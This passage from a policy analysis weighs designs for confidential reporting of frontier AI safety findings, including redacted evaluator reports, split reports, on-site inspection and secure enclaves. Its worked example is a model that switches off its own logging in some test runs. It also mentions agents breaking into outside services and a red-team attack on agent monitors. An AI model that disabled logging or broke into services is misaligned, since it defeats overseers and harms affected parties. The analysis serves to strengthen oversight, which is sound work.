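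None of these critics has shown that officials favoured anyone, and the secrecy would make it hard to show. Publishing only the decisions would not help much, because there are so few of them. Suppose the office delays half of all models on their merits. A company that submits two models would still have a one-in-four chance of having both approved without delay, so two quick approvals would not be proof of favouritism. Outsiders would need to see the reasons for each decision.

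Mistakes may be a more common problem than corruption. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed out that the public can't examine the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks, or see who is helping to shape the framework. Outside researchers who could see the benchmarks might notice, for example, that a test was too easy or that a model could recognise it as a test.

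Smaller developers object for commercial reasons. Nolan reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the companies making them don't know whether they could submit one. They fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Being left out might also help them, because they would face fewer obstacles than the leading companies they are trying to catch. Without seeing the framework's text, they can't tell which effect to plan for.

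*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which more than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. Londoño goes further than most and argues that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. That seems too strong, because secret testing still makes users safer if it finds a flaw and the company fixes it before release. But users can't know how often that happens.

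### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

If independent evaluators examine the same model and publish their findings, outsiders can also check the regulator by comparing those findings with what the government did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence".

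Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the talks. The companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and they worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and banning anyone from evaluating two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also stop an evaluator from noticing that one company's safeguards were much weaker than another's.

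Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies to this claim. Anthropic said the claim did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports until they understood its models. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, so the companies' positions may have softened before the story appeared.

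On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would read that material and publish their conclusions and reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

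Another problem is that developers may pay their own evaluators. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from the inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer for both income and evidence has good reason to avoid disputing redactions.

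### What a redacted report can tell the public

Outsiders can still learn a lot from a redacted report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment from inside the company, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers.

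Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers so know that METR had better evidence than it could publish, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. In its first risk report on four large developers, METR had also let each company approve which non-public evidence appeared.

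Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict as well as the verdict itself. They have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and they need the evidence to develop good standards. A financial auditor can report that a company's accounts are in order because accountants broadly agree on what that means, whereas experts who read the same evidence about an AI model may disagree completely.

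Two versions of an Anthropic risk report from August show how public wording can hide detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording fits that figure, but it would fit 1.5 equally well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. Because it had read the private version, it could also tell readers that the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

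### Totals, ratings and bare confirmations

A regulator that cannot publish even a redacted report might publish anonymised totals, as California plans to, but readers may still be able to work out which company is involved. Suppose the regulator announces that one of five developers had a model that switched off its logging. The other four have a strong reason to say publicly that it wasn't theirs, and the fifth company's silence would then identify it. The regulator could avoid this by pooling the results. If each developer's model went through 1,000 runs, and one model failed 12 times while the other four failed twice between them, the combined figure would be 14 failures in 5,000 runs, or 0.28%. That would protect the company with 12 failures, but it would also hide that its model was much worse than the rest.

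Ratings let customers compare models without learning how to attack them, but they are only as informative as the standard used. If the pass mark is a failure rate of 5%, a model that fails in 1.2% of runs and one that fails in 4.9% get the same grade.

A regulator can publish its methods and results while keeping the underlying files secret, as American bank regulators have done. Bank examiners give each bank a confidential rating from one to five, which the bank is not allowed to reveal. But in 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve tested whether 19 large banks could survive a deeper recession, then published its method and the results for each named bank. The banks' individual loan records stayed secret. An AI office could similarly publish its rules and each company's failure rate but withhold the prompts that produced the failures.

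At a minimum, a regulator can publicly confirm that a review took place. People would then know that officials had a chance to look at a model, but not what they found or whether they asked for changes. A company might still advertise the review as a sign of approval. The confirmation would be more useful if it included the review date and the exact version of the model, because a developer can change a model after the review.

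### Legislators who ask to see the evidence

Legislators can ask to see secret evidence and then tell the public whether it supports what the company or regulator has said. Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, tried this in November 2026 by asking Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

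Byrne's argument is good because a few legislators reading a report privately would not help Anthropic's competitors unless somebody leaked it. The difficulty is enforcement, since a Commons committee can order people in Britain to produce documents, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666.

Congress has more power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas, and it may not want to embarrass an administration of its own party. If someone defies a subpoena, the Justice Department, which is part of the administration, decides whether to prosecute, so Congress may need help from the administration it is investigating.

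Legislators can also question the government without seeing any secret documents. In September the chair of the House of Commons science committee (2026) asked Britain's AI minister what rules required companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and whether those rules were adequate. She said she would publish the answer. In Australia, a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages about the Medicare breach.

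### Whistleblowers

Only someone inside the company or the regulator may be able to reveal that a secret decision was wrong. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks from punishment by the developer if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. This helps if the company has misled the regulator, but less if the regulator already knows about the danger and has done nothing, because the law does not protect an employee who then goes to the press. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026, go further and can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time.

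American government employees have some protection too. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency, which had recently warned of a possible hijacking, was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save money. He told a reporter, members of Congress objected, and the agency reversed the decision within a day. It fired him three years later. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that federal whistleblower law could protect him, because the agency's own rules, not a statute, specifically forbade the disclosure.

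An official at an AI safety office who told a reporter that the office had ignored the 12 logging failures might rely on MacLean's case. The government would reply that the Trade Secrets Act is a statute. If the government had classified the findings, the official would have no protection for telling a reporter. The official would have to go to an authorised recipient instead, such as an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency. The White House, which ran the August framework, has no inspector general.

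Rules that limit a report to staff who need to know also make whistleblowing less likely. Suppose 12 people know that an office has cleared a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is about 46%. If the office restricts the report to four people, the chance falls to about 19%.

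## Which designs give regulators candid findings they can act on?

A good reporting law would encourage companies to be frank, let the regulator act on what it learns, leave injured people able to prove their case, and let outsiders judge the regulator. No single design does all of this, but two of the six compared here come closest. One is a split report, which treats test results and legal advice differently, and the other is inspection inside the company. Each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, so a law could sensibly use both.

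### A report that only the regulator reads

The simplest design seals the whole report, so nobody outside the agency may read it or use it in a lawsuit. The US government already handles some AI findings roughly this way under the June 2026 executive order on models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

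A seal should make companies somewhat franker, since the breach lawyers worried mainly about plaintiffs, but it won't reassure a company that fears the regulator itself. How much the seal harms injured people depends on whether it covers only the filed report or every document the company hands over. If it covers every document, the company in the example report could keep document A, the raw results, and document B, the engineer's memo, from plaintiffs by attaching them to its filing. Under either version, the public couldn't tell whether the regulator had understood the findings or acted on them.

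### A public report with redactions

A company could instead publish its findings and black out only what would help attackers or rivals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for reports by outside evaluators. It calls for a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company has not yet followed. The company would see the report before publication and could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

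This design serves the public and injured people well, but a company that writes its own public report has reason to be vague, because anyone who might use the report against it can read it. An evaluator has less reason to be vague, though redactions can still remove the information readers most need. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

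### Can a company redact bad news by calling it privileged?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that companies should not be able to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable, but could redact privileged material. This exception is sound because publishing document C, the lawyer's assessment of liability, would waive the privilege towards everyone, and a company facing that risk would never let an evaluator see the document.

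But the exception for privileged material could make the rule ineffective. In the Workday case, a judge held that bias test results were privileged because lawyers had directed the tests. An AI company could have its lawyers commission the 1,000 test runs and then black out the 12 failures as privileged. Amodei's rule forbids redacting with a bad motive, but the company could cite privilege as a lawful reason whatever its motive. Few safety tests would meet Workday's conditions today, but the exception would give companies a new reason to arrange their tests to meet them.

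Legislators could prevent this by limiting the exception to legal advice and requests for it, so that it never covers failure counts or descriptions of how a safeguard performed. The company would have to list each privileged redaction with its date, author and purpose, as parties to American lawsuits do, and a judge could read disputed passages privately. Document C would then stay private, but the company could not withhold the figure of 12 in 1,000. The company might still claim privilege for document B if a lawyer had asked the engineer to write it, but the evaluator could publish its own opinion of the safeguard.

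### Splitting test facts from legal advice

A split report has a compulsory part, where the company answers fixed questions about its tests, and an optional part, where it can add legal analysis. The regulator may act on the answers. A non-waiver clause like the one in banking law lets the company keep the legal analysis from everyone except the regulator.

Bowen and colleagues propose much of the compulsory part, including standard methods and definitions for the results that developers give the government. Definitions matter because companies have described test versions of their models as "low-refusal" or "without guardrails" without saying how often the models still refused. A regulator comparing two such results could easily conclude that the more dangerous model was the safer one. Bowen and colleagues would also require at least a public statement of whether the model had crossed set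 thresholds.

Fixed questions make it harder for companies to be vague. The phrase "isolated logging irregularities" does not answer a question about how many runs failed, and a company that gives a false number is plainly lying. The design works less well for opinions like the one in document B, which is neither a test result nor legal advice. The EU's code of practice deals with this by having companies describe the limitations of their safeguards, and an American form could do the same. But regulators cannot write questions about a danger that nobody has foreseen, and a company that runs a shallow test can still answer every question truthfully.

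### A go-between

Companies could report to a third party, which would pass the findings on to regulators. NASA does this for pilots, but there are too few AI developers for a third party to hide their identities. It would have to offer something else, such as expertise or independence.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's testing of models' hacking abilities. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers. Agencies would still make the final decisions. This would put a second group of experts between the developers and the National Security Agency, which would take some extra time. However, the centres depend on the Defense Department for their work, which might make them slow to criticise it.

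Anthropic's draft bill would use private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain kinds of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours. That duty would not cover the 12 logging failures, which are worrying but pose no imminent risk. If several companies' models had begun to switch off their logs, each evaluator might know about only one case, and the regulator might hear of none. A go-between therefore helps enforcement only if it must also report findings that are not urgent.

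### Inspectors inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check that the company was keeping its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspection is also common in nuclear power and meat production.

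An inspector can read the raw results and talk to the engineers, and so depends less on how the company's lawyers word a summary. Inspectors may also find problems the company has missed. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, which even a fully candid report from the company could not have included.

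When a company sets the terms, outside investigators' access can be very limited. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

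A private evaluator also cannot order a repair. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the company's board, and to the government only if those steps fail. That gives the company a fair chance to fix the problem, but the delay could be harmful if the danger is to outsiders, as it was in the Medicare breach. A mandatory scheme could require inspectors to tell the regulator and the board at the same time.

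Inspection may require only a small team by government standards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Doing a study of that size at five companies every quarter would occupy about a dozen people. However, few people have the skills, and each study would answer only one large question.

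How much inspectors need to see depends on what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far each could see into a model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. More questions and more computing power helped more than deeper access when auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the model's internal workings was decisive when they had to catch a developer that had reported the model's answer to a different question. Both experiments used small, simple models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier models, but they suggest that a regulator can check an honest company's failure rate without seeing the model's internal workings and may need that access to catch a dishonest company.

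### Testing in a sealed computer

Even with inspectors on site, a model's owner and its evaluator may each need information that the other wants to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem. For example, a regulator may need to run a model whose weights the company will not hand over, while the company wants to see the regulator's test questions. The regulator has good reason to refuse, because the company could train the model on the questions, and some of them may contain dangerous biological information.

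A secure enclave offers a way round this. It is a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data inside. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK's AI institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds the software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Once both had approved the test program, the enclave ran it and produced certificates proving that it had run nothing else. Anthropic could read the program but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. The test itself took less than two hours.

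The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were also public, so the trial had no real secrets to protect. Beers and Toner say the method needs significant engineering work before it can handle the largest models. Testing agents this way would also be harder than running a list of questions, because agents need tools and realistic tasks.

A company cannot soften a score that an enclave calculates, and a regulator could publish the score without revealing the questions. But in the trial either side could veto any calculation. Beers and Toner suggest a law could require companies to cooperate with important research. A company might also load a safer model into the enclave than the one its customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing else about it, which would help if someone also checked the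 released model's number. Even then, an enclave runs only the calculations people request. It would never produce the engineer's memo, and an injured person would learn the score but little about its cause.

### How the six designs compare

Nobody has tried these designs against one another, so the grades below are judgements.

| Design | Frankness | Enforcement | Injured people's evidence | Public oversight |
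|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed report | Fair: less fear of plaintiffs, but not of fines | Fair: the regulator can act, but nobody sees if it doesn't | Fair if the seal covers only the filed report, otherwise poor | Poor |
| Public report with redactions | Poor if the company writes it, fair if an evaluator does | Fair: vague findings are hard to act on | Good | Good, unless redactions remove the main evidence |
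| Split report | Good on whatever the form asks | Good | Good: the company's own records stay available | Fair: failure counts are public, methods are not |
| Go-between | Fair: depends on trust | Poor if it passes on only emergencies | Fair | Fair if it publishes its findings |
| Inspection | Good | Good if inspectors report to the regulator | Good: the records stay with the company | Fair |
| Joint secure testing | Good, but only on the question tested | Fair: it gives a reliable score without a cause | Poor | Fair |

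### The example report under a split report and inspection

Suppose the law requires a split report. The company must state on a form how many runs it carried out, how many failed and in what circumstances, which version it tested, and what weaknesses it knows of in its safeguards. It must therefore report that the model switched off its logging in 12 of 1,000 runs and that the safeguard against this is inadequate. It would have to report the inadequate safeguard even if it had told the engineer not to write document B. The company can add document C without making it available to plaintiffs. The regulator can then order a repair and another 1,000 runs before release. If the model later hurts someone, the injured person can demand documents A and B from the company.

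The form fails if the company lies, for example by reporting two failures instead of 12. An inspector could rerun 300 of the tests on the company's computers. The chance that at least three of the 300 fail is about 70% if the true failure rate is 1.2%, but only about 2% if it is 0.2%, as the company says. Three failures would therefore be a good reason to read all the original results. The inspector could also ask the engineer whether the safeguard works. The raw results could stay on the company's premises, out of government files.

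Inspection alone has a different weakness because an inspector without a form would not know which 1,000 runs to read. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. Inspectors can use the form to decide where to look, and companies have a reason to fill it in honestly if they expect an inspection.

### Secrecy that follows the report and then ends

Congress should keep the filed report from FOIA requesters by stating that it is exempt under section 552(b)(3) of title 5. Citing that section would avoid the kind of dispute that arose over the gun-tracing statute. The exemption should name what it covers, such as test methods and descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses. It should not cover the number of test runs and failures, which the regulator would publish once the company had repaired the fault, or after 90 days at the latest. Companies would then know before writing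 the report which answers would become public.

Every copy of a report should have the same protection. A state or foreign agency would receive a copy only if it accepted the same rules, and the federal law would override state records laws for those copies. In the earlier example of 20 state offices, if these rules cut each office's chance of disclosing a report from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one office discloses it would fall from 33% to just under 10%.

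Secrecy should also have an end date, because findings remain useful to historians and researchers long after they stop being useful to rivals and attackers. Three years after filing might be reasonable, with an extension for any passage that would still help someone defeat a safeguard in use. A much later date would hurt plaintiffs, since many states give injured people only two or three years to sue. Publishing the failure count early would also help plaintiffs, because they would know there were failures to ask about.

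### What stays available to plaintiffs

The law should keep the filed report, and drafts written only to prepare it, out of lawsuits. Like Congress's 2022 law on cyber incident reports, it should not protect any other records or the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still demand documents A and B.

The non-waiver clause should state that giving a document to the regulator, an inspector or a licensed verifier does not waive any privilege against anyone else. It has to name verifiers because a clause limited to government agencies would not cover them. It should also state that the results of legally required tests are not privileged, whoever directed the tests. Otherwise the clause would encourage companies to put lawyers in charge of every test.

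### Making omission cost more than candour

A use limit should be narrow. The regulator could not fine a company on the basis of its report alone if the company had reported the problem on time and was repairing it. The regulator could still order repairs and use evidence it found elsewhere. The limit would not apply if the company had concealed results, and it would never stop the regulator from restricting a model that posed an imminent danger or from warning the people at risk.

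A narrow limit does little for frankness. In the earlier example of a $20 million fine, it left the company with an expected fine of $18 million after a candid summary and only $2 million after a vague one. An extra penalty for omissions can reverse that. If d is the chance that the regulator discovers the failures anyway and P is the extra penalty in millions of dollars, candour is cheaper when

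d(20 + P) > 18.

With a 10% chance of discovery, the extra penalty must exceed $160 million. If inspections raise the chance to 50%, it need only exceed $16 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation falls far short of both figures. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would pass the lower one after 16 days, if courts applied it to incomplete reports as well as missing ones. However, very large penalties may frighten companies into sending the regulator more material than it can review. Fixed questions with limits on the length of the answers would reduce that risk.

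A penalty for not reporting won't work if the company can reasonably claim that it had nothing to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason, and it wants a broader reading of the law and stronger incentives to report voluntarily. An American law could help by giving the same secrecy and limit on use to reports that companies file in good faith when they are unsure whether they must.

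### What plaintiffs' lawyers and transparency advocates would say

A plaintiff's lawyer would object that the filed report may be the clearest account of what the company knew, and that a right to the underlying facts is useless to someone who doesn't know they exist. Publishing failure counts would partly address this objection, and requiring companies to keep test records would do more. The law could also let a judge open the filed report if the company had lost or destroyed its own records, or if a company witness contradicted the report in court. Those exceptions would make companies slightly more guarded but pose little risk to honest ones.

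Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for the harm they cause. That principle supports the plaintiffs, because a law that preserved the right to sue but hid the evidence would weaken liability in practice.

Advocates of stronger regulation would say that a frank report alone does not make anyone safer. ARI, an advocacy group, complained in 2025 that California's SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The law also has no systematic way to check what companies report. Singer and colleagues support SB 53's approach but agree that California needs to strengthen independent assessment and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The lack of a duty to reduce risks is a bigger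 problem when reports are confidential, because the public cannot press a company to fix a problem it has never heard of.

The regulator therefore needs the power to order a repair or a delay, and the threshold for using that power matters as much as the quality of the report. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The 12 logging failures would probably not meet that test, however candidly the company described them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

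Transparency advocates object that experts disagree about what the evidence on AI risk means, yet under a split report most of them could not read the test methods for three years. By then the company would have replaced the model, and people would have used it relying only on the regulator's judgement. Congress could partly meet this objection by letting a few outside researchers, perhaps at the federal research centres, read the full reports under the same secrecy rules and publish their disagreements with the regulator, but everyone else would still have to trust the regulator and those researchers without seeing the evidence.
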